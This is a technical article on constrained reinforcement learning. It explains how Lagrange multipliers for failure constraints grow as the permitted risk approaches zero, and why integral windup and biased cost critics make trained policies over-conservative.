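# Multiplier growth and the dominance of survival terms in constrained reinforcement learning

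## Constrained reinforcement learning and the price of failure

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a program to do a task as well as it can while keeping some measured harm, such as a walking robot's falls or a chemical tank's overflows, below a set limit. A popular method subtracts a penalty from the program's score for every failure. During training, the method raises the size of this penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier, while failures are too frequent and lowers it once they are rare enough. When the limit is zero or close to it, the multiplier can grow until avoiding failure outweighs the task, and the program learns to do very little.

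### The learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program) observes the current state of its environment at each step and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for picking actions, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, such as the distance it just moved forward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. A critic is a second learned function that predicts the return from a given state. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the expected return fastest. Training estimates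 this direction from sampled episodes, and a step along it makes the actions in high-return episodes more probable.

An ordinary problem asks only for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π). A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost, which builds up over an episode just as reward does, and a limit d on its expected total, J_C(π). ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever path led there.) In the notation of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the problem is:

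maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object to replacing the constraint with a large negative reward for failure. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode. The return is the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to them to measure an explosion that may kill people in the same units. They also point out that although a big enough negative reward will generally make the agent avoid the explosion, the designer does not know what probability of explosion remains. A constraint lets the designer state the acceptable risk directly and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty that produces it.

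### Survival as a constraint

Suppose that failure ends the episode, as a crash would. Geibel and Wysotzki send the agent from any error state into an absorbing state, which it can never leave. This transition has a cost of 1, and all others have a cost of 0. An episode's total cost is therefore 1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, so the undiscounted expected cost equals the failure probability, ρ, and d becomes the largest failure probability that the designer will accept. Papers on chance constraints usually write this limit as δ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses the same method with two failure states. The first represents an event such as a two-legged robot hitting the ground and has a cost of 1. The agent passes through it once, then stays in the second forever.

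It matters that the agent incurs the cost of failure only once, because many systems instead charge a cost for every step in an unsafe state. The expected total is then the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this number is never smaller than the failure probability, but it can be far larger. For example, if a policy enters an unsafe region in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps each time, its failure probability is 0.01 and its expected cost is 0.5. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number of unsafe steps would reject this policy, even though it exactly meets a 1% limit on failure probability.

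Discounting changes the quantity again, because a failure at step t now adds γ^t to the cost instead of 1. The discounted cost is therefore never larger than ρ and gives more weight to earlier failures. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 has a discounted cost of about 0.0066, which satisfies a limit of 0.01. Wagener and colleagues interpret the discounted constraint as a limit on a weighted average of the failure probabilities over all horizons, with longer horizons weighted less. When d is zero, discounting in principle does not change which policies satisfy the constraint, since any chance of failure at a finite step makes the discounted cost positive.

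There are still good reasons to discount. Geibel and Wysotzki found that their algorithm is guaranteed to converge in finite problems when reward and risk share one discount factor, but may oscillate when they do not. They suggest learning with the discounted risk while checking the undiscounted risk against the limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also discount, because their robot experiments went better that way. They penalize each unsafe step and scale the limit to match the discounting. By their formula, with γ = 0.99 and an episode of 101 steps, a nominal failure limit of 1% guarantees only a limit of about 1.7%. Tightening the nominal limit by the same factor restores the 1% guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

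### Three strengths of constraint

A limit on expected cumulative cost, J_C ≤ d, is the weakest of the common constraints because it bounds only the average, so individual episodes can vary widely. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a small problem in which the agent can go left, gaining one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and stop. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The average damage is 5, but a sixth of the episodes have no damage and about 13% have more than 10. If damage must stay at or below 5 in every episode, the optimal policy goes left five times and then stops.

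A chance constraint, ρ ≤ d, limits the probability of a bad event over the whole episode. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, prefer it for engineering because roughly half of the episodes may exceed the limit under an expected-cost constraint. Their objection is fair where cost is a spread-out quantity such as damage or energy. It doesn't apply to the one-off failure cost, because the expected cost is then the failure probability, which makes the two constraints the same.

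An almost-sure constraint requires its condition to hold with probability 1. For survival this means ρ = 0, or d = 0. Wachi and colleagues observe that such constraints usually give more safety but less reward. In a noisy world there may be no policy that satisfies them. Geibel and Wysotzki's test problem is a six-by-six grid with two goal squares and error squares along two edges, where each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. An unlucky run of moves can carry the agent from any non-goal square to an error square, so no policy achieves ρ = 0 there, and Geibel and Wysotzki set their limit at 0.13. *Saute RL* (2022) treats the almost-sure case by attaching an infinite cost to violation. If an optimal policy still has a finite total cost, it must satisfy the constraint with probability 1. The practical version replaces infinity with a large finite number, which usually gives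 a good approximation.

### The multiplier as a price

Most algorithms for these problems begin by folding the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and the multiplier to decrease it. While λ is fixed, the constant λd does not affect which policy is best, so the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the original reward minus λ times the cost. With the one-off failure cost, this subtracts λ from the reward for each failure. The penalty λJ_C is the survival term of the objective.

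The multiplier λ is therefore the most expected return the agent will give up per unit reduction in failure probability. If λ = 200, the agent will give up as much as 2 points of expected return to cut its failure probability by one percentage point. Failure usually reduces return even without the multiplier, since an episode that ends early earns no further reward, and the λ penalty is added to that loss.

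The right value of the multiplier λ depends on how much caution reduces the return on a task. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mapped this by training policies at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks and plotting return against cost. The upper edge of such a plot shows the highest return achievable at each cost, and its slope is the extra return gained per additional unit of permitted cost. A fixed λ selects the point where the slope equals λ. On a task in which a robot steers towards goals among hazards, tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 cut the average return from 23.8 to 5.8, even with a multiplier chosen for each limit. On another, in which the robot circles within boundaries, the same change reduced the return only from 45.2 to 43.4. The average cost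 of the policies on that task was below 5 under either limit, so the constraint hardly restricted them.

The multiplier λ is small on Geibel and Wysotzki's board. Their algorithm weights the task's value by ξ and the risk by 1, so λ is 1/ξ. It starts at ξ = 0, which ignores reward, and raises ξ until the risk from some square exceeds the limit. It stopped at ξ = 0.64, which makes λ about 1.6, when reaching a goal is worth 1. The policy that ignored reward still had an average value of 0.442, compared with 0.46 for the policy that ignored risk, because reaching a goal on this board also ends the danger. Avoiding risk would not give an agent the same reason to pursue the task if it could stay safe by standing still.

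### How training sets the price

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, and finding it by trial means training a new policy for every guess. Primal-dual methods look for it during a single run. They alternate between improving the policy for the current λ and correcting λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. If the policy exceeds the limit, J_C − d is positive and the price goes up. If the policy has room to spare, the price comes down, though never below zero, since a negative price would reward failure.

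As long as the multiplier λ stays above zero, repeated updates make it equal to its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences between cost and limit. Peng and colleagues describe it as the sum of the constraint violations over previous iterations, and Stooke and colleagues identify the rule as integral control, in which a controller responds to accumulated error. When a policy has just become safe, its cost is therefore still weighted by a multiplier that all the earlier unsafe policies raised.

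The standard convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Consider the highest value of L that any policy can reach at each λ. For a fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ, and the maximum of many straight lines is a convex curve, so every local minimum is global. The slope of the curve at λ is −(J_C − d), where J_C is the cost of the best policy at that λ. When the policy is the best one for the current λ, the update rule is therefore gradient descent on this curve. The minimum gives the right value of λ, provided that Slater's condition holds (some policy must satisfy the constraint with room to spare).

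All of this depends on measuring J_C at the policy that is best for the current λ. If λ changes as fast as the policy does, the measured cost belongs to a policy still adjusting to an earlier value of λ, and the correction may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Training therefore uses two timescales, a fast one on which the policy and critic settle as if λ were constant and a slow one on which λ changes. Spoor and colleagues trace this scheme to work by Borkar in 2005. Stooke and colleagues point out its drawback, that training may pass through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. In practice the policy never quite settles between updates, so λ can move away from the right value even if it starts there.

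When the failure limit d is tight, the running sum can rise much faster than it falls. An untrained policy fails often, so each update adds nearly its whole failure rate to the sum. Once the policy is safe, an update can subtract at most d. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the required safety probability is 0.999 and the policy has already reached 1, so the sum falls by only 0.001 per update, however far it has overshot. With d = 0 it cannot fall at all. The policy follows the combined gradient ∇J − λ∇J_C, and if λ is large enough, the second term is so much larger than the first that the reward hardly affects what the agent learns. This dominance of the survival term leads to over-conservatism, in which the agent gives up more reward than the failure limit requires. According to Peng and colleagues, the policy can keep deteriorating long after it has become safe.

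## How large the multiplier must be as the permitted risk approaches zero

The right value of the multiplier λ, written λ*, depends on the problem and the failure limit d, but not on the training method. As d falls to 0, λ* stays modest in some problems and grows without limit in others. If no policy can meet the failure limit, λ* does not exist.

### The multiplier as a slope

Let J*(d) be the highest expected return that any policy can reach with a failure probability of at most d. J*(d) never falls as d increases, because every policy that meets a tighter limit also meets a looser one. It is also concave, meaning that its curve never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. This is because an agent can choose at random between two policies at the start of each episode. For example, if one policy returns 10 with a failure probability of 0.02 and the other returns 6 and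 never fails, choosing each with equal probability gives an average return of 8 with a failure probability of 0.01.

As on Spoor and colleagues' plots of return against cost, the right multiplier λ* is the slope of this curve at d. When the penalty has the right size, no policy scores higher on the penalized objective than the best constrained policy does, so every policy π satisfies

J(π) ≤ J*(d) + λ*(J_C(π) − d)

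The right-hand side is a straight line through the point (d, J*(d)) with slope λ*. Every policy lies on or below this line, so the line touches the curve from above. At a corner of the curve, several slopes satisfy the inequality, and each is an optimal multiplier.

Since the curve of best return against the failure limit d is concave, its slope λ* never decreases as d shrinks. A riskier policy with a higher return also sets a minimum for λ*. Suppose the best policy within d = 0.001 returns 4, while a riskier policy returns 10 with a failure probability of 0.02. The riskier policy gains 6 points of return for 0.019 of risk beyond the limit, so λ* must be at least 6/0.019, or about 316. With a smaller multiplier, the riskier policy would have the higher penalized score.

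### Slater's condition and its bound

Slater's condition, the existence of a policy π̄ with J_C(π̄) strictly less than d, gives a maximum for λ*. Putting π̄ into the inequality above and rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J*(d) − J(π̄)) / (d − J_C(π̄))

The numerator is the difference in return between the best constrained policy and π̄, and the denominator is how far π̄'s risk is below the limit d. For example, let π̄ be a policy that stands still, never fails and returns 0, on a task where no policy returns more than 100. The bound on λ* is then 1,000 for d = 0.1, 100,000 for d = 0.001 and 100 million for d = 0.000001.

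A better choice of π̄ can give a much smaller bound. If π̄ is the best policy that never fails, the bound equals the average slope of the curve between 0 and d, which may stay moderate however small d is. At d = 0 the formula gives no bound, because it requires a π̄ with a failure probability strictly below d, and a probability cannot be negative.

The values that λ takes during training have a similar bound. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, derived one for wireless networks in which each base station has an energy budget and each phone may switch stations only a limited number of times. Each limit has its own multiplier. They assume that some policy stays within every limit by a margin of at least s, that each policy update comes within ε of the best possible penalized objective, and that no policy in training exceeds the first policy's reward by more than c. When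 the multipliers' combined size exceeds (c + ε)/s, the violations, weighted by their multipliers, have a negative sum, so the updates mostly reduce the multipliers. If the update steps are small, this keeps the combined size below a ceiling slightly higher than (c + ε)/s.

With c = 1 and ε = 0, the main term of this ceiling is 10 when s is 0.1 and 1,000 when s is 0.001. Jeong and colleagues also bound the average violation over K training episodes by a quantity proportional to the ceiling divided by √K. When s is small, dividing it by ten therefore requires about a hundred times as many episodes for the same guarantee. Their proof uses the expected violation in each episode, but their algorithm uses the observed violation, which is noisier.

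Slater's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a finite multiplier. The condition does not hold at d = 0, but λ* may still be finite there, depending on how actions lead to failure.

### Problems with a finite threshold

Failure can become unavoidable well before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that it will hit them even if it brakes at once. This car has already left the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

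*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty can enforce a risk limit of zero in deterministic systems, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. The theorem assumes that an agent outside the viability kernel fails within at most T_f steps, whatever it does. The penalized problem subtracts a penalty p once, on failure, and discounts it like the reward, so p takes the place of λ. Under these conditions, there is a threshold penalty p*. For every p above p*, all optimal policies of the penalized problem stay inside the kernel whenever they start there, and they achieve the highest return of any safe policy.

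The proof compares leaving the kernel with staying in it. An agent that leaves can collect reward for only a limited time before it pays p, and by then discounting has shrunk the penalty by a factor of no less than γ^T_f. A large enough p therefore makes every state outside the kernel as unattractive as the designer wishes. Once the best way of leaving is worth less than the worst way of staying, no optimal policy leaves. In discrete time this happens for every p above

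p* = [R_out × (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T_f

Here R_out is the highest reward available outside the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent inside it. R_leave is the highest reward for any other action, and V_min is the best safe return from the least favourable state in the kernel. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and take the worst case in which V_min = 0. The formula then gives these thresholds:

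| Longest time to failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| T_f = 10 steps | 12.7 | 22.9 |
| T_f = 50 steps | 68 | 2,150 |

The large number in the last column comes from dividing by γ^T_f. With γ = 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for only about 0.5% of its size, so it must be about 200 times larger than the reward it has to cancel. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalize the earlier one. The theorem also gives no finite threshold if T_f has no upper bound. T_f can be unbounded in smooth continuous-time models, where the time to failure may grow without limit as the starting state approaches the edge of the kernel.

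The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may be enough. It is exact for an example in which a robot drives along a shelf and may fall off one end. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling, so this badly chosen reward encourages it to jump. Rewards are discounted with time constant τ, and the shelf takes 5 time units to cross. With τ = 1, the threshold is about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 time unit and about 295 if it lasts 5. A larger τ gives later rewards more weight, which does not always lower the threshold. For the shorter fall, the threshold drops from about 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.4 at τ = 1, then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10 because the reward lost during the drive counts for more.

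The required penalty depends as much on the reward function as on the dynamics. Massiani and colleagues computed thresholds for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded only the exact target state, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, since the satellite could earn reward on its way to failure. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to reach 136, because some safe states became less attractive than states from which failure was inevitable.

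Above the threshold p*, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the optimum, because a policy that never fails never incurs it. An oversized multiplier would therefore do no harm if training found exact optima. In practice, Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, because a very large one can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve. They write that it is an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network only approximates the values.

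Thomas and colleagues reached a similar threshold independently. In their formulation the agent, once it has failed, receives −C on every later step forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). If failure follows within H steps of becoming unavoidable, optimal policies are safe whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106, which is a single penalty of about 10.6. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the single penalty is about 1,930. Both figures are slightly lower than those of Massiani and colleagues, who allow for two more steps of reward and one more step of discounting.

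This rule lets an algorithm calculate its penalty instead of building it up from past failures. Thomas and colleagues recompute C during training from the range of rewards observed so far. When they fixed C by hand, larger values reduced failures but slowed learning of the task, even though in theory the optimum stays the same.

Their algorithm, like many others, also includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies failure penalties combined with this kind of bonus. With a bonus of weight α, the optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value. Every action keeps some probability, so no finite penalty reduces the risk of a fatal action to zero, but a small difference in value can make that risk very small. With α = 0.1 and a single choice between a safe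 and a fatal action, the fatal one has a probability of 1% if its value is 0.46 lower, and of one in a million if its value is 1.38 lower.

### Why the right penalty may not select a safe policy

The threshold theorem applies to d = 0. When the constraint allows some risk, even the optimal multiplier may not determine which policy to choose. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that can stay in a safe state for a reward of 0, or leave it for a reward of 1 and then fail. The discount factor is 0.1 and the risk limit is 0.01. In their calculation, an agent that leaves with probability θ has an expected return of 0.1θ and a discounted risk of 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit therefore leaves with probability 0.1.

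The agent receives the penalty p one step after the failure counts towards the risk, so the penalized objective is 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). The best policy is to always leave when p is below 10 and to never leave when p is above 10. At p* = 10 the objective is zero for every θ, so an agent that always leaves, with ten times the permitted risk, scores the same as one that never leaves and gets no reward. The correct policy is also optimal at p*, but the penalized objective does not distinguish it from the others.

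This happens because J*(d) is a straight line in this problem. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the correct penalty is 10 whether the limit is 0.01 or one in a million. A tighter limit therefore does not always require a larger multiplier. At d = 0, any penalty above 10 removes the ambiguity by making staying the only optimal choice. For a positive limit, no single penalty can remove it, because the right policy must mix the two actions in a specific proportion.

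### When the price has no finite limit

Random disturbances can make the threshold disappear. Massiani and colleagues discuss such disturbances only briefly. They expect, but do not prove, that their theorem still holds if designers replace the viability kernel with the invariance kernel, the set of states from which some controller avoids failure whatever the disturbance. If the invariance kernel is empty, they recommend allowing some risk, and they expect penalties for failure to lower the quality of the resulting policies.

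Thomas and colleagues sketch a version of their own rule for random systems. Call an action dangerous if the chance of eventual failure is at least a, however well the agent behaves afterwards. Suppose that every dangerous action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least b. For rewards between 0 and 1, the main condition on the penalty is then

C > (1 − bγ^H)/(bγ^H − a)

With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and a = 0.01, the equivalent single penalty is about 23 if b = 0.9 and about 12,100 if b = 0.02. It goes to infinity as bγ^H falls towards a, because the penalty then lowers the value of acceptable actions almost as much as that of dangerous ones. Thomas and colleagues also state that b cannot exceed a. If that always held, bγ^H would be smaller than a and no penalty would work. The rule is therefore useful only when the dangerous actions are clearly riskier than all the others.

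Many control problems have no such gap, because a little more caution always makes failure less likely. For example, a robot might choose a safety margin m, the distance it keeps from a ledge. Its reward is −m, since a wider margin means a longer route. A random gust pushes it towards the ledge by an amount drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the robot falls if the push exceeds m. For a failure limit d, the best policy uses the smallest margin that keeps the probability of falling at or below d.

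Widening the margin by a tiny amount x costs x in reward. It lowers the failure probability by φ(m)x, where φ(m) is the height of the bell curve at m. The reward lost per unit of risk removed is therefore

λ* = 1/φ(m)

| Failure limit d | Margin m | Optimal multiplier λ* | Expected penalty λ*d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 297 | 0.30 |
| 0.000001 | 4.75 | 202,000 | 0.20 |

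Between the first row and the last, the multiplier grows about 35,000-fold, while the reward lost grows less than fourfold. For small d the multiplier is close to 1/(md), so it rises almost in inverse proportion to the limit. A huge λ* therefore means that removing the last of the risk loses a lot of reward per unit, but so little risk remains that the total loss can still be small. The average penalty shrinks from row to row, but in the last row the robot would incur it as a single penalty of 202,000 in one episode out of a million.

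The optimal margin depends only weakly on the multiplier. If λ is ten times too large in the last row, the margin grows from 4.75 to about 5.2, and the robot gives up about 10% more reward. If λ is ten times too small, the robot falls about 11 times in a million episodes instead of once. An exact solver could therefore tolerate a multiplier that is much too large in this problem, as it could in the problems with a finite threshold.

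The multiplier can grow without limit even when the disturbance has an upper limit. If the push is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, extra margin reduces the risk at a constant rate. λ* is then 1 for every d, and any larger multiplier leads the robot to choose m = 1, where it never falls. If the probability density of the push instead falls linearly to zero at 1, the failure probability is (1 − m)², and λ* is 1/(2√d), which is 500 for a limit of one in a million and has no finite value at d = 0. A margin of 1 would still prevent every fall, but any finite multiplier leads the robot to choose a margin of 1 − 1/(2λ), which is slightly too small.

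In problems with finitely many states and actions, the curve J*(d) consists of finitely many straight pieces, so its slope at zero is finite as long as some policy never fails, though it can be very large. If a gamble earns 1 point and causes failure with probability q, the agent refuses it only when the multiplier exceeds 1/q. For a one-in-a-million risk, the multiplier must exceed a million.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a general estimate with the same dependence on rare events. Their algorithm, RESPO, keeps the multiplier below a cap, λ_max, and they ask how high this cap must be for lower cost always to take priority over higher reward. The discounted return can change by at most R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward. They take the smallest possible change in expected cost to be γ^T × H_Δ ×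 P_min, where T is the length of an episode, H_Δ is the smallest non-zero difference between two cost values, and P_min is the smallest non-zero probability of reaching a state in the sampled episodes. The cap must then exceed

R_max / ((1 − γ) × γ^T × H_Δ × P_min)

For R_max = 1, H_Δ = 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 100, this estimate is about 27,300 when P_min is 0.01 and about 273 million when P_min is one in a million. The second figure is 273 times what the agent needs to refuse the one-point gamble, because the estimate assumes that the largest possible gain in return comes with the smallest and latest possible cost. The estimate is also less rigorous than a theorem, because P_min is the probability of reaching a state, which need not be a failure, and two randomized policies can differ in failure probability by less than P_min. It still captures the general pattern that the multiplier needed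 for absolute priority grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest event that matters.

### Limits that no policy can meet

If the safest policy has a failure probability ρ_min greater than d, there is no optimal multiplier. Suppose one episode in 500 starts with the car already too close to the pedestrian to stop. Then ρ_min is at least 0.002, and no policy can meet a limit of 0.001. No policy can meet a limit of zero on Geibel and Wysotzki's grid either.

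Each update then adds at least η(ρ_min − d) to λ. With η = 10, ρ_min = 0.002 and d = 0.001, the multiplier grows by at least 0.01 per update, or at least 1,000 over 100,000 updates. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy stops changing once λ is large enough. It then has the lowest possible failure probability, so increasing λ further doesn't make it safer, and the reward only affects the choice among equally safe policies.

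A multiplier can rise steadily even when the limit is feasible, because λ* may be very large. If training keeps the policy close to the best one for each λ, the size of the multiplier's steps can help show whether the limit is feasible. The steps shrink towards zero as the failure probability approaches d if the limit is positive and feasible, but level off at η(ρ_min − d) if it is infeasible.

When d = 0, the robot at the ledge is between these two patterns. It can bring its failure probability arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, so λ rises forever in ever smaller steps. For large λ, the failure probability is about 1/(λm), and m changes very slowly. The multiplier therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, so training four times as long approximately doubles it.

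## Why the multiplier rises fast and falls slowly

The multiplier λ is a running sum of past violations. Each violation is ρ − d, which is negative when the policy is within the limit. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) points out that λ is large after a long period of violation. Unless λ then falls quickly, it pushes the policy further inside the limit than the designer asked.

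### A limit of zero

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, give a short, informal argument for what happens when d = 0. Suppose that the expected cost J_C always lies between 0 and some maximum B. With d = 0, the multiplier's update is

λ ← max(0, λ + ηJ_C)

When the cost limit is zero, no update can lower λ, because J_C is never negative. As λ grows, the cost term comes to dominate the policy's gradient. If the limit is B instead, J_C never exceeds it, so λ falls to zero and training optimizes only the reward.

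Moskovitz and colleagues use this argument to explain why extreme limits rarely make training swing back and forth between safety and reward. They conclude that a problem with an extreme limit is close to an ordinary single-reward problem, which standard methods can solve. This describes the training dynamics well, but a designer who sets d = 0 still wants the highest return among the policies that never fail. Training on cost alone may produce any of those policies, including one that stands still.

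λ stops growing if the failure probability reaches exactly zero, so their claim that λ will always be increasing is slightly too strong. It then keeps its value unless a later failure raises it permanently. For example, if a nearly safe policy fails once in 10,000 episodes and η = 1, λ grows by an average of 0.0001 per update, or 10 over 100,000 updates.

### Small positive limits

When the limit d is positive, one update can raise λ by up to η(1 − d) but lower it by at most ηd. At d = 0.001, the largest increase is 999 times the largest decrease.

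In an example with η = 1, an untrained policy fails in about half of its episodes. Over 20 updates, its violation falls steadily from 0.4875 to 0.0125, averaging 0.25, so the sum reaches 5. The policy then becomes perfectly safe, and each safe update subtracts d = 0.001, so the sum takes 5,000 more updates to return to zero. With the same early violations, it would take 50 safe updates at d = 0.1 and 5 million at d = 0.000001.

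Training only has to bring λ down to λ*, which may be well above zero. If λ* is 2, the excess is 3 and takes 3,000 safe updates to remove. That count assumes the policy never fails, which is when λ falls fastest. A policy with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, lowers λ by only 0.0005 per update and takes twice as long.

The step size η scales the increases and decreases equally, so a smaller η does not reduce the number of updates needed to bring the sum back down. It lowers the peak of λ for a given history of violations, but a lower λ also penalizes violations less, so they may continue for longer and add more to the sum.

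Control engineers call this problem integral windup. Suppose a heater sets its power according to the sum of past temperature errors. On a cold morning, the sum keeps growing even after the heater reaches full power. When the room reaches its target temperature, the large sum keeps the heater on, and the room overheats until the errors above the target cancel the sum. This happens fairly quickly because the room can exceed its target by several degrees. A policy can at best be perfectly safe, so with d = 0.001 it can exceed its safety target by at most 0.001, and the multiplier falls slowly.

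Once the multiplier λ is large, raising it further can have little effect on policy training. Peng and colleagues divide each policy step by 1 + λ to keep its size steady, which gives the safety gradient a weight of λ/(1 + λ). Raising λ from 5 to 50 increases this weight only from 0.83 to 0.98, so the policy becomes safe hardly any sooner, but λ then has ten times as far to fall.

### Noise, small batches and biased critics

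In these examples, the policy becomes perfectly safe and training measures its failure probability exactly. Neither is usually true in practice.

During training, agents choose actions partly at random to explore, and some of these random actions cause failures. If the noise causes a fatal action once in 100,000 steps, an episode of 200 steps fails with probability of about 0.002. With d = 0.001 and η = 1, λ then rises by 0.001 per update, even if the same policy would never fail without the noise. The increase stops only if the policy learns to stay further from danger or to act less randomly. A designer could instead measure the cost with the noise switched off, but this requires extra episodes and ignores the failures that exploration causes.

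Small batches make the measured failure rate jump. In a batch of 100 episodes, one failure counts as a rate of 1%, which is ten times a limit of 0.001. That batch adds 0.009 to the sum, and it takes nine batches without failures to remove it. These errors mostly cancel over a long run because the measured rate is correct on average, except when λ is near zero, where the update rule keeps every increase but cuts off any decrease that would make λ negative. A small batch also can't show that a policy has become safe. It takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.001.

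Off-policy methods need fewer new episodes because they reuse data from earlier policies. They estimate the current policy's cost with a cost critic, which predicts future cost instead of return. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why errors in this critic are more harmful than errors in a reward critic. Reward predictions can be far off and still improve the policy if they rank the actions correctly. But training compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit d, so a small error can move λ in the wrong direction. For example, if d = 0.001, the true failure probability is 0.0005 and the critic predicts 0.003, the update adds 0.002 to λ when it should subtract 0.0005.

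A plain cost critic tends to make the opposite error and underestimate cost. Training favours actions with a low predicted cost, including those whose predictions are low only by mistake. The critic then learns from these low predictions when estimating the cost of other states, which spreads the error. Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, a common off-policy method, on two example tasks and compared its predictions with the average cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies satisfied the constraint poorly. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes the poor safety of most off-policy Lagrangian methods to the same bias.

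Correcting this bias can push λ too high instead. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and estimate the cost as their average prediction plus k times their standard deviation, so disagreement raises the estimate. Without this margin (k = 0), their method violated the constraint much more often, and on two tasks it never settled on a policy that satisfied the constraint. When k was too large, the agent earned less reward. If the limit is near zero, even slight disagreement can put the estimate above the limit, and λ then keeps growing even though the policy is safe. The margin may also fail when costs are rare. On one such task, the critics did not overestimate the cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from so few costs.

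To reduce unnecessary caution, they also replace λ in the policy gradient with

max(0, λ + c(estimated cost − d))

where c is a positive constant. When the policy is safe but λ is still large, this lowers the effective weight at once. In their tests, a larger c reduced oscillations but slowed the improvement in reward. The correction has little effect at very small limits, because a safe policy's estimated cost can be at most d below the limit. Cancelling a λ of 5 at d = 0.001 would require c = 5,000, and a violation of 0.25 would then add 1,250 to the weight.

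### Stopping the sum while the violation is large

Peng and colleagues designed their separated proportional-integral Lagrangian method, SPIL, specifically to prevent windup. To the usual running sum (the integral term), SPIL adds a proportional term, which depends only on the current violation, as the weight in a plain penalty method does:

I ← max(0, I + K_S(ρ − d))

λ ← max(0, K_P(ρ − d) + K_I × I)

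Here, I is the running sum, and the constants K_P and K_I set the strength of the proportional and integral terms. The factor K_S depends on the size of the violation. In the main experiments, K_S is 0 when the violation is above 0.2, so the sum does not change. K_S is 0.3 for violations between 0.05 and 0.2, and 1 for anything smaller, including negative violations. Engineers call this technique integral separation.

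In the example with 20 unsafe updates, the first 12 violations are above 0.2 and add nothing to the sum. The next six are added at 30% of their size and the last two in full, so the sum reaches only 0.275 instead of 5. It then takes 275 safe updates to return to zero, compared with 5,000. While violations are too large to be added to the sum, the proportional term pushes the policy towards safety. With K_P = 15, a violation of 0.4 raises λ to 6 immediately, and this part of λ disappears when the violation does.

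Peng and colleagues tested SPIL in a simulation in which one car follows another whose speed varies at random. The following car earns reward for driving fast, staying close behind the leader, and avoiding hard acceleration and braking. The gap must stay above 2 metres throughout a period of 40 steps, or 4 seconds, with a probability of at least 90% in one version and 99.9% in the other, so the failure limit d is 0.1 or 0.001.

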